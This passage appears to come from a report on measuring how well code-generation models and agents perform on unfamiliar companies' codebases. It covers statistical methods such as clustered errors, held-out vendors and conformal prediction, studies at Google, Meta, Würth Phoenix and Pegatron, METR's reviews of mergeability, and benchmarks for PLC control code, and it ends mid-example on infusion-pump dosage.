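Software now makes clustered standard errors easy to calculate, but the evaluator has to choose the right groups. The description of *evalci*, a Python library from 2026 that implements them, emphasises repeated attempts at the same question. Grouping attempts by task accounts for the model's own randomness, but the evaluator has to group tasks by vendor to account for differences between vendors.

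*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) shows how much the choice of unit can matter. Lewis ran one model in two configurations of a harness that differed mainly in what they did when the context window, the text a model can read at once, was full. On 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, one configuration resolved 43 and the other resolved 72. A test that used the task as its unit gave a *p*-value below 0.0001, which means that a difference this large would rarely occur by chance if the configurations were equally good.

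Lewis then averaged the differences within each repository and counted how many repositories improved. The improvement in resolved tasks was no longer statistically significant after a correction for six such tests. The new configuration may well be better, since this test ignores the size of each improvement and has little power with so few repositories. If only five repositories changed and all five improved, the *p*-value would still be 0.0625. On SWE-Bench Pro, where resolved tasks rose from 31 to 72 out of 316, the improvement remained significant.

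Comparing two models takes fewer vendors than predicting either model's score at a new vendor. If both models struggle at the same vendors, those vendors lower both scores and have little effect on the difference between them. Miller gives a formula for such paired comparisons that accounts for clustering. Eighteen vendors might be enough to show which of two models is better on average, even though they leave Arden's own rate very uncertain.

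### Leaving out one vendor at a time

An evaluator with few vendors may not want to reserve some of them only for testing. She can instead use leave-one-vendor-out testing, in which each vendor is the test vendor once. With Brook, Calder and a third company, Dunmore, she would first choose prompts and settings using Brook and Calder, then test on Dunmore. She would start again with Brook and Dunmore and test on Calder, then start again with Calder and Dunmore and test on Brook. Each score therefore comes from a vendor that wasn't used to choose the prompts and settings being tested.

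Leaving out each vendor in turn requires one round of tuning per vendor, and the scores are not fully independent because the rounds share most of their tuning data. It also can't remove a vendor's code from pretraining. But it would catch a common problem, which is tuning that may not carry over to new tasks. Lewis chose the harness settings partly from earlier runs on the same families of benchmarks, and acknowledges that the study did not test how well this tuning carries over to new tasks. Repeating the tuning with each repository left out in turn would have tested that.

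Leaving out vendors after the test can also show whether one of them dominates the result. Russo recalculated the intraclass correlation for resolution time 392 times, each time without one repository. The estimate with all repositories included was 0.39. Removing one repository lowered it to 0.31, removing another lowered it to 0.36, and every other removal changed it by less than 0.01.

The evaluator can check a prediction interval in a similar way. For each of 18 vendors, she would calculate the interval from the other 17, widen it to allow for chance in the remaining vendor's few tasks, and see whether that vendor's score falls inside. About one miss would be normal for a 95% interval. Four or five would suggest that the bell curve or the estimate of r is wrong.

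### Prediction guarantees for grouped data

Conformal prediction calculates prediction ranges without assuming a bell curve. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) extends it to a new group, such as a new vendor. The method is most useful for a graded outcome, because a prediction that a task will "pass or fail" covers both possible results and so gives no information.

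An evaluator might want an upper limit on how many hours an engineer will spend correcting the agent's work on a task at a new vendor. If she has tested 18 vendors, she gives each a weight of 1/19 and divides it equally among that vendor's tasks. She gives the last 1/19 to an imaginary task that takes infinitely long to correct, which stands in for the new vendor. She then sorts all the tasks from shortest to longest correction time and adds up their weights in that order. The upper limit is the correction time at which the total reaches the confidence level she wants.

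For a 90% guarantee, the limit is the correction time that covers 95% of the tested tasks, with every vendor counting equally. No finite limit can give a 95% guarantee, because the 18 vendors together have a weight of only 18/19, or 94.7%. Adding a nineteenth vendor would make the limit finite, but it would equal the longest correction time in the test.

The guarantee applies to the average over many new vendors, so a 95% guarantee would hold even if the limit were right for every task at 19 out of 20 vendors and wrong for every task at the twentieth. Lee and colleagues offer a stricter variant for repeated measurements, which restricts this unevenness but can give much wider ranges when the underlying predictions are poor.

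### When the next vendor is different

All these methods assume that the next vendor comes from the same population as the tested ones. Miller assumes that the groups are independent draws, while Lee and colleagues assume that they are exchangeable, meaning that any of them was equally likely to be the new one. An evaluator can justify this by listing 500 potential customers and choosing 18 at random. The private codebases in SWE-Bench Pro all come from startups, and they may not include anything like a twenty-year-old pump controller. Arden's true success rate could therefore lie outside the range of 12% to 82% more often than one time in 20.

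The assumption can fail in less obvious ways. If six of the 18 startups hired the same contractor, those six provide less information than six unrelated companies would. Companies that agree to share their code may have tidier code than those that refuse. The tasks chosen from each vendor must also be representative. If the evaluator includes only changes that came with tests, the results may not apply to the parts of Arden's software that have no tests.

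Arden could look only at companies similar to itself, but this would probably narrow the range less than it might hope. In Russo's study, traits of the pull request, the agent and the repository together explained 41% of the variation in resolution time between repositories. If similar traits explained the same share of the differences in success rates, Arden's margin would shrink from about 35 points to about 27.

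Arden would learn more from a small test on its own code. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) distinguishes predictions for a new group from those for a group that already has data, which can be enough on its own. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) covers the case in between, where the new group has only a few observations.

Under the two-level model, local results quickly become more useful than results from elsewhere. If r is 0.1, nine of Arden's own tasks provide as much information about its success rate as knowing the exact average for all vendors. If the code-generation model resolves six of 20 tasks at Arden, the best estimate gives Arden's 30% a weight of about 0.69 and the other companies' 47.1% a weight of about 0.31. The result is 35%, with a margin of about 17 points. Using only its own 20 tasks, Arden would estimate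 30%, with a margin of about 20 points. Including the 18 other companies narrows the margin by only about three points and could bias the estimate if Arden is unlike them. About 80 tasks of its own, spread over the projects where it plans to use the code-generation model, would reduce the margin to about 10 points.

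## Coding models measured inside companies

Some companies have tested code-generation models on their own software, which is the kind of test that would help Arden. These studies use real bugs and sometimes real reviewers, but the code isn't always new to the model, because some companies had first tuned the model on it.

### Google's internal bugs

Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*, tested a coding agent on 178 bugs from Google's issue tracker. People reported 78 of them, and automatic tools reported the other 100. Half of those 100 came from sanitizers, which watch a running program for faults such as reading memory out of bounds. The other half came from a tool that looks for order-dependent tests, which pass or fail depending on which tests ran before them.

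The researchers started with bugs that Google had fixed between 26 June and 30 August 2024, a period they chose partly to avoid contamination. They kept bugs only if tests could check the fix, and dropped any with a fix of 150 lines or more or a report containing images. They checked the tests against the human fix, as SWE-bench does. Finally, they removed by hand any bug whose test required a name or text that the agent could not have inferred. OpenAI later found many faults of that kind in SWE-Bench Pro.

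To see how Google's bugs differ from SWE-bench's, they compared SWE-bench with 2,000 Google bugs from an early stage of this selection.

| | SWE-bench | Google sample |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Python | mainly Java, C++, TypeScript, Kotlin and Python |
| Reports with at least two likely code names | about 60% | 18% |
| Fixes under 100 lines | almost all | about 40% |

Google's fixes also changed more files, and the changes within a file were further apart. An agent can start its search from a function named in a report, but most of Google's reports gave it little help of this kind.

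The 150-line limit may have removed many of the harder bugs. Rondon and colleagues say that 90% of Google's bug fixes are under that limit, but in their sample only about 40% were under 100 lines. Both figures could be right only if about half of all fixes fell between 100 and 150 lines, or if the researchers measured different sets of fixes or counted lines differently.

The agent, Passerine, ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro and could search Google's code, edit files and run tests. It made 20 attempts at each bug, with at most 25 steps per attempt. The researchers called a patch plausible if it passed the bug's tests, and valid if they reviewed it manually and judged that it did the same thing as the human fix.

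| Who reported the bug | Bugs | At least one plausible patch | At least one valid patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78 | 25.6% | 17.9% |
| Sanitizers | 50 | 78% | 62% |
| Order-dependence tool | 50 | 68% | 24% |

Over both kinds of machine-reported bugs, the rates were 73% for plausible patches and 43% for valid ones.

The order-dependent tests show how a weak test inflates a score. Each bug report gave one order in which the tests failed, and a patch counted as plausible if the tests passed in that order, even if they would still fail in another. Of the 34 bugs with a plausible patch, 12 had a valid one, compared with 14 of 20 for human-reported bugs. Some patches the researchers called invalid may have been acceptable, since a bug can have more than one good fix.

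These percentages count a bug as solved if any of Passerine's 20 attempts produced a plausible patch. For human-reported bugs, the success rate of a single attempt could be anywhere from 1.3%, if only one attempt succeeded on each solved bug, to 25.6%, if all 20 did. An engineer who received 20 patches would also have to work out which were right.

Passerine did much better on machine-reported bugs, partly because their reports explain how to reproduce the fault. Among attempts that produced no plausible patch, it had edited the right file in 53.8% of those on machine-reported bugs and 3.5% of those on human-reported bugs. In one attempt, it tried to use a print command to ask the user which files were missing, although no user was there to answer. Arden could probably get better results from any agent by writing fuller bug reports, whether or not the agent knows Arden's code.

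Rondon and colleagues did not fine-tune Gemini 1.5 Pro, but they don't say whether its original training data included Google's internal code, so it is unclear how new the code was to the model. They did not run Passerine on SWE-bench, so there is no public score to compare with the internal one. Gemini 1.5 Pro is far behind current models, and a newer agent would probably fix many more of these bugs.

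### Tuning on Meta's code

Meta released an autocomplete tool called CodeCompose to its engineers in spring 2023. In *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale*, Murali, Maddila and colleagues (2024) describe how Meta built it from InCoder, a public model with 1.3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned InCoder on a few billion lines of Meta's code, then tested it by hiding all or part of a line in each of 20,000 other Meta files and counting how often the model restored the missing text exactly.

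| Model | Python | Hack | Flow (JavaScript) | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public InCoder | 23.1% | 14.2% | 18.6% | 23.4% |
| Tuned on Meta's code, original training method | 35.5% | 37.8% | 30.8% | 24.2% |
| Tuned on Meta's code, new training method | 48.8% | 57.7% | 52.2% | 40.0% |

Murali and colleagues present the improvement from the first row to the last as evidence that tuning on internal code helps, but the last row also includes a change in training method. The new method hid code only at the points where the tool would later offer suggestions and gave the model each file's path and language, so the training closely resembled the test.

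The middle row is better evidence of what Meta's code contributed. With the original training method, tuning added about 12 points in Python and Flow, 24 in Hack and less than one in C++. Meta created Hack, so some of the large gain there probably came from learning the language rather than the company's conventions. The new method added another 13 to 21 points. Nobody trained a model with the new method on public code alone, so the table doesn't show how much of that second gain also depended on Meta's code.

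Murali and colleagues assigned each file to training or testing by a calculation on its path. The 20,000 test files were absent from the tuning data, but no vendor was held out. The split was effectively random within one company, so a test file's neighbours could be in the training set. This is a sensible test for Meta, whose engineers use the tool in the same repository, but it provides little evidence of how CodeCompose would perform at another company.

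The first row comes closer to a vendor-held-out test, because InCoder had trained only on public material and would have seen little of Meta's unpublished code. But the researchers did not repeat the test on public files, so we can't tell whether 14 to 23% is low for this model.

After CodeCompose's release, engineers accepted 22% of the suggestions they saw, and accepted suggestions made up 8% of the code they wrote. These figures measure use rather than correctness, since an engineer can accept a wrong line and correct it afterwards. Murali and colleagues analysed comments from 70 engineers, only six of whom were unfavourable. One complained that CodeCompose suggested functions that did not exist, whereas the older autocomplete had suggested real ones. The researchers acknowledge that engineers might hesitate to criticise a tool their coworkers had built.

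### From open-source code to an industrial partner

Mock, Forrer and Russo (2025), in *Cross-Domain Evaluation of Transformer-Based Vulnerability Detection on Open & Industry Data*, kept a company's code out of tuning altogether in some of their runs. Their partner was Würth Phoenix, an Italian company that makes business-management software. They fine-tuned CodeBERT, one of the small models in *JavaVulBench*, to classify functions in the programming language PHP as vulnerable or safe, using three sets of functions:

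| Source of the functions | Projects | Functions | Marked vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Würth Phoenix | 8 | 64,333 | 9.6% |
| Open-source business-management software | 19 | 238,161 | 9.1% |
| Popular open-source projects of any type | 21 | 206,647 | 23.6% |

CodeBERT's original training data was public code, so the versions tuned on open-source functions had probably not been trained on the company's code, apart from any code its programmers had copied from public sites. The experiment is therefore a vendor-held-out test with a single vendor.

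The model tuned on the company's own functions reached an F1 of 70.7% on other functions from the company. The models tuned on open-source code had lower precision and F1, but their recall held up much better. The model tuned on equal numbers of vulnerable and safe examples from popular projects found a larger share of the company's vulnerable functions than any model tuned on the company's own code. Models tuned on the company's code transferred less well, missing many of the vulnerable functions in open-source projects.

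Mock and colleagues suggest that the model learned about a wider variety of vulnerabilities and coding styles from the popular projects. That may be so, but a detector can also raise its recall by flagging more functions of every kind, and the lower precision fits this explanation. Training on projects with the same type of product as Würth Phoenix gave lower recall on its code than training on the general ones.

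The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers split the company's functions at random, which favours the model tuned on them, so the drop from its F1 of 70.7% to the open-source models' scores overstates the effect of a new vendor. The labels are also less certain than those in *JavaVulBench*, which uses publicly reported flaws. Here, the labels come from two programs that scan code for suspicious patterns. A high score means that CodeBERT's predictions match those programs' results, which could both be wrong about the same function.

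Mock and colleagues then used the model tuned on popular projects to build a review tool, and asked 13 of the company's staff for their opinions of it. The security expert was only moderately enthusiastic, which the researchers attributed to specialists' fear of losing their role. A simpler explanation is that someone who already checks code for vulnerabilities would have to deal with the tool's many false alarms.

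### A coding agent in production

Newer agents can change production code directly, which makes their errors harder to count. In *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, Peng, Lin and Lee (2026) followed one developer at the Taiwanese electronics company Pegatron through two 28-day periods. The developer used Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the first period, and GLM-5.1 and 5.2 in another agent, Opencode, in the second. The company ran compressed versions of the GLM models on its own machines. These were general models that had to navigate a private codebase.

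Of the developer's commits, 45.9% repaired a fault with Claude and 74.9% did with GLM, although the total amount of changed code was similar. Among tasks of similar difficulty, the odds that a commit was a repair were between 2.6 and 4.9 times as high with GLM as with Claude.

The share of repairs is only a proxy for correctness. A developer who commits every small correction separately will have more repairs than one who combines them, and a fault that nobody notices produces no repair. The GLM period came after the Claude period, so some of its repairs may have fixed earlier code. The model, the agent and the compression all changed at once, so the 29-point difference can't be attributed to any one of them. In the SWE-Bench Pro scores that Peng and colleagues cite, Opus 4.8 led GLM-5.2 by only seven points. A share of repair commits and a resolve rate are too different to compare, so these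 figures don't show whether private code widens the gap between the models.

The results from Google, Meta and Würth Phoenix can't be meaningfully averaged either. Google's study counts bugs with at least one correct patch in 20, Meta's counts exactly restored lines, and Würth Phoenix's measures agreement with two scanning programs. Even with a common measure, results from four companies would give only a rough idea of what to expect at another. Three of the four studies have only company employees as authors (one of Meta's also works at a university), and a company may be less willing to publish a bad result about its own tool. Running the same agent with the same settings on a public benchmark would make each result much easier to interpret.

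### Passing tests and being accepted

Someone usually has to approve a change before it enters a codebase, and passing the tests is only one of the requirements. In *Research Update* (2025), staff at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed the work of an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's changes passed all of the human programmers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). The staff reviewed 15 changes in detail and judged none ready to merge.

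Four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each one, while the original programmers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. None of the four changes was acceptable, but the sample is so small that the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 53% at the 95% confidence level. The reviewers were also not the people who decide which changes these projects accept.

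METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) corrects both problems. Four maintainers, the people who approve changes to a project, reviewed 296 changes by five models to scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. Of these, 265 had passed SWE-bench's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes. They did not know whether a person or a model had written a change, and they could accept it or request improvements.

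The reviewers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, although the projects had merged all of them years before. Standards may have changed since then, and reviewers disagree about style. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Acceptance was about 24 points below the rate of passing the tests after this adjustment, and about 35 points below without it. Even with the adjustment, roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

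Some of these changes were merely untidy, but others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the reported problem. Overly strict reviewing can't explain the whole gap, because even when METR counted every change that a maintainer rated as more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the models scored only about half as high as they did on the tests.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The 68% rate is based on 47 human fixes, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's error bars don't include. If the true rate were 55%, the adjusted gap would be roughly 17 points; if it were 81%, the gap would be roughly 30. The gap appeared in all three projects, which is reassuring given how few there were.

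The conditions favoured the human fixes in some ways and the agents in others. Most programmers had been able to revise their work after reviewers' comments, while the agents had one attempt. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the old fixes. But METR told maintainers to ignore missing tests, a fault in all four of the passing changes in the earlier review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and later models may write code that maintainers accept more often. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems.

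All three projects are in SWE-bench, so the models were probably very familiar with their code. Unfamiliarity therefore doesn't explain the gap. The gap could be wider at a company whose conventions appear in no public code, or narrower at one that cares less about documentation than a large open-source project does.

Arden could find out by combining Google's method of choosing bugs with METR's reviews. Suppose it gives an agent 80 recently fixed bugs, and the agent's changes pass the tests for 40 of them. Arden's engineers then review those 40 changes, mixed with 40 of the original human fixes and without the authors' names. If they accept 18 of the agent's changes and 32 of the human fixes, the agent has fixed 22.5% of the bugs without further help, less than half the 50% that passed the tests. Arden could then return the 22 rejected changes to the agent with the reviewers' comments and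 see how many it repairs on a second attempt. The reviewers should come from teams that did not write the original fixes, because they might otherwise recognise them.

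## Code generation for medical, transport and infrastructure systems

Mistakes are more dangerous in software that controls machines, because a wrong output can injure someone before an engineer notices it. Researchers have tested code-generation models on more than a thousand tasks that involve programming one type of machine controller, the programmable logic controller (PLC). PLCs are small industrial computers that run pumps, conveyor belts and power equipment in factories and utilities. Some transport systems also use them, for example in the power supply of electric railway lines.

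A PLC repeats a cycle called a scan, in which it reads its inputs, runs its program once and updates its outputs. The program keeps some values from one scan to the next, such as how long a switch has been on. Code that handles a single set of inputs correctly can therefore still go wrong over a sequence of scans.

The international standard IEC 61131-3 has long defined five languages for PLCs: ladder diagrams (which look like electrical circuits), function block diagrams, sequential function charts, Instruction List and Structured Text. Most experiments with language models use Structured Text, which resembles Pascal. Each controller manufacturer extends the standard in its own way. Siemens has a dialect called Structured Control Language, and many smaller manufacturers use the CODESYS programming platform.

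The software vendor is usually a different company from the controller's manufacturer. If Arden, the pump maker from the earlier examples, programs a Siemens controller, the vendor is Arden. A new customer can therefore give a model both an unfamiliar codebase and an unfamiliar dialect.

### One timer in two dialects

Suppose Arden wants a pump to start once the water level has been low for five seconds. The main part of the program for CODESYS might look like this:

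```
VAR
    LevelTimer : TON;
END_VAR

LevelTimer(IN := LevelLow, PT := T#5S);
Pump := LevelTimer.Q;
```

TON is the standard's on-delay timer. `IN` starts it, `PT` sets the delay, and `Q` turns on when the delay has passed. For a Siemens controller, the same program might look like this:

```
VAR
    LevelTimer : TON_TIME;
END_VAR

#LevelTimer(IN := #LevelLow, PT := T#5S);
#Pump := #LevelTimer.Q;
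```

CODESYS rejects the Siemens version because CODESYS has no `TON_TIME` timer type and doesn't allow names to begin with `#`, which Siemens uses to mark local variables.

An engineer could correct this example in a minute, but other differences require a new design. *AutoPLC* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares two versions of a queue, which returns items in the order they arrived. The Beckhoff version uses pointers and object-oriented methods. The Siemens version depends on a Siemens data type called Variant and a special instruction for copying it. The dialects can also differ in how a program executes, so the same code might compile on two controllers and behave differently.

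### Compiling for Siemens and CODESYS

AutoPLC is a harness that generates Structured Text for a chosen dialect. It plans the program, retrieves three similar programs as examples, looks up the manufacturer's functions and writes the code. It then sends the code to the manufacturer's compiler and tries up to three times to correct any errors. AutoPLC used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its model.

Yang and colleagues tested AutoPLC on 914 tasks from three collections: the CODESYS version of OSCAT, an open-source library; Siemens' library of general functions; and a set of tasks from a Siemens programming competition. The percentages in the table are the shares of programs that compiled.

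| | OSCAT (CODESYS) | Siemens library | Siemens competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 718 | 151 | 45 |
| Median length of the human solution | 20 lines | 69 lines | 76 lines |
| GPT-4o alone | 35.5% | 8.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 57.7% | 15.2% | 26.7% |
| AutoPLC without example programs | 85.1% | 60.3% | 73.3% |
| AutoPLC without compiler feedback | 84.8% | 66.2% | 64.4% |
| AutoPLC | 92.9% | 92.7% | 91.1% |

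Without AutoPLC, both models did much worse on the Siemens tasks than on OSCAT. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited knowledge of Siemens' extensions, but the Siemens programs are also more than three times as long. The types of error give this explanation some support. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 2.12 errors per program in calling instructions on Siemens' library, such as calling one that doesn't exist, compared with 0.05 on OSCAT. That difference is far greater than the difference in length, although the two compilers may not report errors in the same way. Testing the models on the same tasks in both dialects would have provided much better evidence.

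Yang and colleagues did not hold out any vendor. AutoPLC's example programs came from the same collections as the tasks, and they excluded an example only if its name overlapped with the task's. When AutoPLC worked on a function from Siemens' library, its examples could therefore include three others from that library.

These examples raised the compile rate by 32 points on Siemens' library and by 8 points on OSCAT. If Arden programmed Siemens controllers, AutoPLC could still retrieve Siemens' published functions, but not Arden's own. On tasks as difficult as those in Siemens' library, its compile rate for Arden would probably fall between 60%, the rate without examples, and 93%, the rate with them.

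Yang and colleagues tested whether compiled programs also behave correctly, using 71 tasks for which both AutoPLC and another harness, MapCoder, had produced code that compiled. AutoPLC's programs passed every test on 35 tasks and MapCoder's on 34, about half each. The paper reports about ten tests per task, but its total of 487 works out to about seven. If half of AutoPLC's compiled OSCAT programs work, about 46% of all its OSCAT programs are correct. The true figure could be lower, because the tests covered only tasks that MapCoder also compiled. MapCoder compiled only 57% of the OSCAT tasks, and those were probably the easier ones.

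Yang and colleagues conclude from this test that the main difficulty is syntax. That may be true for models used alone, but AutoPLC has largely solved the syntax problem and still fails at least one test on about half of these tasks.

Three engineers and two doctoral students also reviewed 41 programs that had compiled, and judged only one unable to perform its task. The reviewers may have missed errors that tests would find, or the tests may have been stricter than the task descriptions. The reviewed programs were also a different sample from the tested ones.

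The reviewers noticed problems that a compiler can't detect. One program used the state of a push button to decide whether a motor could safely change direction. The relay that switches the motor responds after a delay, so the button's state doesn't show what the motor is doing. Another program didn't check for a frequency of zero or below, which could cause an error while the machine was running.

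### Fine-tuning and formal verification

In *LLM4PLC*, Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned versions of Code Llama on 596 files from the OSCAT library and tested them on 40 other files from it. The test therefore used new files, but no new vendor or toolchain. Their best set-up, a 34-billion-parameter model with a grammar checker, passed on 29 of the 40 files (72.5%). They say the pass rate measures correct syntax and meaning, but a file only had to compile to pass. They also ran a formally verified program on a miniature factory with a Siemens controller, which shows that the method can work on real hardware but not how often.

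*Agents4PLC* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) uses several cooperating agents to write code and formally verify it. A formal verification tool takes a program and a requirement, such as "the pump never runs while the tank is full", and looks for any sequence of inputs that would violate the requirement. The tool for these tasks is *PLCverif* (Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez, 2022), which the physics laboratory CERN developed to check its own controllers, including those in safety systems, and released as open source in 2020.

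Formal verification can cover far more input sequences than ordinary tests, but it checks only written requirements, and only within the tool's model of the program.

Yang and colleagues later ran other systems on the 23 tasks that Liu and colleagues had published:

| System | Programs that compile | Programs that meet the formal requirements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 82.6% | 43.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 78.3% | 52.2% |
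| Agents4PLC | 100% | 60.9% |
| AutoPLC | 100% | 78.3% |

AutoPLC leads Agents4PLC by only four tasks, and Yang and colleagues took the Agents4PLC figures from its paper because they could not reproduce the system. Liu and colleagues designed the tasks around features of Structured Text and did not hold out a vendor, so the scores don't show how Agents4PLC would perform on a company's existing codebase. *SemaPLC* (2026) comes closer to testing this by adding tasks that depend on the rest of a project to a 117-task version of the benchmark.

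The engineer Heiko Koziolek and his co-authors have studied PLC programs since the early days of ChatGPT. They wrote a collection of prompts for control tasks and tried them on GPT-4 for *ChatGPT for PLC/DCS Control Logic Generation* (2023). *LLM-based Control Code Generation using Image Recognition* (2023) used GPT-4V to write programs from diagrams of a plant's pipes and instruments. The paper left manufacturers' notations and existing function blocks (reusable pieces of control code) to future work.

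In 2024, Yang and colleagues reported that their system retrieved proprietary function blocks and inserted them into the programs it generated. This is important for a company like Arden, whose engineers would expect a model to use the blocks they have already tested. *Spec2Control* (2025) evaluated the generation of control logic from written descriptions for several plants. A test of that kind could hold out one plant at a time, as leave-one-vendor-out testing does with vendors.

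In *Automated Control Logic Test Case Generation using Large Language Models* (2024), Koziolek and colleagues had GPT-4 write tests for a function block that ChatGPT had written to convert decimal numbers to hexadecimal. The block ran, but the tests showed that it gave wrong results for negative numbers.

### Checking the outputs after every scan

Newer models write valid Structured Text much more often. For *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in September 2026 on CycleBench, a benchmark of 301 tasks. Each task has a description, a hidden reference program and one or more sequences of inputs. The evaluators run the model's program and the reference program on the same inputs and compare all outputs after every scan. The model fails the task if any output differs.

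CycleGen, the researchers' own harness, has the model write tests first and then five versions of the program. If a version doesn't compile, CycleGen returns it to the model once for repair. It then chooses the version that does best on the tests.

| Model | Compiles | Behaves correctly | Behaves correctly with CycleGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96.7% | 84.4% | 86.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.7% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
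| GLM-5.2 | 89.0% | 79.7% | 87.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 78.1% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 72.8% | 82.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 80.4% | 71.1% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 80.1% | 69.8% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 69.1% | 58.5% | 73.8% |

GPT-5.5 wrote correct programs more often than the older GPT-4o, but for both models, the share of programs that behaved correctly was about 12 percentage points lower than the share that compiled. GPT-5.5 wrote 291 programs that compiled, and 37 of them did not behave correctly. An adapted version of LLM4PLC, which returns compiler errors to the model, raised the number of GPT-5.5 programs that compiled to 299 but did not increase the number that behaved correctly, which went from 254 to 253.

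In one task, a light had to stay on for a set time after a motion sensor stopped detecting movement. The generated program ran its timer before giving it the sensor's current value, so the timer used the value from the previous scan. The light came on one scan late, and after that the program's output matched the reference. A one-scan delay is usually harmless for a light, but it might not be for a machine that has to stop.

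Tests can easily miss errors like this. Chen and colleagues examined 157 programs, written by five of the models, that ran but gave wrong outputs. Comparing only the final outputs would have missed 98 of these failures, and comparing outputs only at every fifth scan would have missed 34. A test that checks only whether a machine ends in the right state may therefore greatly understate the error rate.

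The models also did much worse on longer programs. When the reference program had at most 20 lines, 87% of the eight models' programs were correct, but only 49% were when it had more than 80. The median reference program has 29 lines. A company's control programs may well be longer, and they have to work with existing code, which CycleBench doesn't test.

Chen and colleagues did not hold out any vendor, product line or toolchain. They collected most of the reference programs from public sources, so the models may have trained on them. Three repositories supplied 54% of the tasks. They also developed and evaluated CycleGen on the same tasks.

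CycleBench can't measure the effect of an unfamiliar dialect either. Its evaluators used one open-source compiler, Matiec, and kept only reference programs that it could compile, which would have excluded programs that depended on Siemens' extensions. GPT-5.5's compile rate of 97% therefore applies to fairly standard Structured Text.

Compile rates can vary widely with the choice of compiler and tasks. With GPT-4o, Chen and colleagues' version of LLM4PLC produced code that compiled in Matiec for 89% of CycleBench's tasks. Yang and colleagues' version, also with GPT-4o, produced code that compiled for 31% of the OSCAT tasks and 7% of those from Siemens' library. The two teams adapted LLM4PLC differently, so the dialect is only one possible cause of the gap. Whatever the cause, a published compile rate may not apply to a company's own controllers.

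A current model may know Siemens' dialect much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Yang and colleagues' tests are too old to show whether it does, and CycleBench did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. *Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents* (2025) deals with a similar problem for models that run on a company's own computers, and cites programming manuals from a third manufacturer, Mitsubishi Electric.

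An evaluator could measure the effect of a dialect by writing 100 tasks that don't depend on any manufacturer's special functions. She would ask a model to solve each one for Siemens, CODESYS and a third manufacturer whose code and manuals weren't used to build the harness. She would compile each program with its manufacturer's tools and run all three versions on the same input sequences. To test an unfamiliar vendor, she could add tasks from Arden's codebase.

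### Rejecting doubtful programs

A harness can make its output safer by withholding programs it can't verify, as SemaPLC does. Chen and colleagues rebuilt SemaPLC with GPT-4o and ran it on CycleBench, where it wrote correct programs for 138 of the 301 tasks (46%), compared with 73% for GPT-4o alone.

The rebuilt system nevertheless released few wrong programs. Of the 75 it accepted, six were wrong, an error rate of 8%. (With so few programs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 16%.) But it did not accept the other 69 correct programs. It rejected 42 and had no valid, complete check for 27. For equipment that can injure people, engineers might prefer this system despite its lower score, as long as they have time to write the missing programs themselves.

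Tests that a model writes for its own code are less reliable. In a small trial on 24 tasks, Chen and colleagues ran 138 sets of model-written tests on the reference programs, which are correct by definition. The programs passed only 75 sets. The other 63 contained at least one wrong expected output, so they could have rejected a correct program. Using such tests to choose between versions of a program still raised the share of correct programs by 1.6 percentage points, but increased token use by about 50%.

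CycleBench's fixed input sequences also don't respond to the program, so its tests can't show whether a small error would correct itself or grow. When a real pump starts, it changes the water level that the PLC reads on the next scan. *PLCWorld* (2026) runs generated programs in a simulated plant that reacts to their outputs.

### Vehicles and medical devices

These experiments don't provide error rates for the software inside cars, aircraft or medical devices. Engineers write much of that software in C, which is far more common in public code than Structured Text, so models would probably write valid code more often. But their training data may not cover a company's internal libraries or the limits of its hardware.

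Many vehicle makers and their suppliers check C code against MISRA C, a set of rules that the British motor industry first published in 1998. The rules forbid or restrict features that often cause faults, such as recursion. Software can check many of the rules, so violations are easy to count, but code can break a rule and still work correctly.

The rules are also largely the same at every company, so a model that has learned them can follow them in a codebase it has never seen and still call the company's braking functions in the wrong order. If a test on held-out vendors counts only rule violations, it could miss most of the effect of unfamiliar code.

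Railway signalling has clearer safety requirements. For example, a program must never give two trains permission to enter the same section of track at the same time. Formal verification suits this kind of rule well, but a program that keeps every signal at red would pass, so an evaluator also has to check that trains can move.

Medical devices raise the same problem. An infusion pump, which delivers a drug at a set rate, can harm a patient by delivering too much or too little. Researchers also test models on writing scripts that analyse patients' records, but those results are a poor guide to how well models write device software, because a script usually works on stored data, while a pump has to respond to its sensors in time and often has little memory.

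Suppose a model has to calculate how many millilitres an infusion pump should deliver, given a rate in millilitres per hour and a time in minutes. At 120 ml per hour for 30 minutes, the correct answer is 60 ml.

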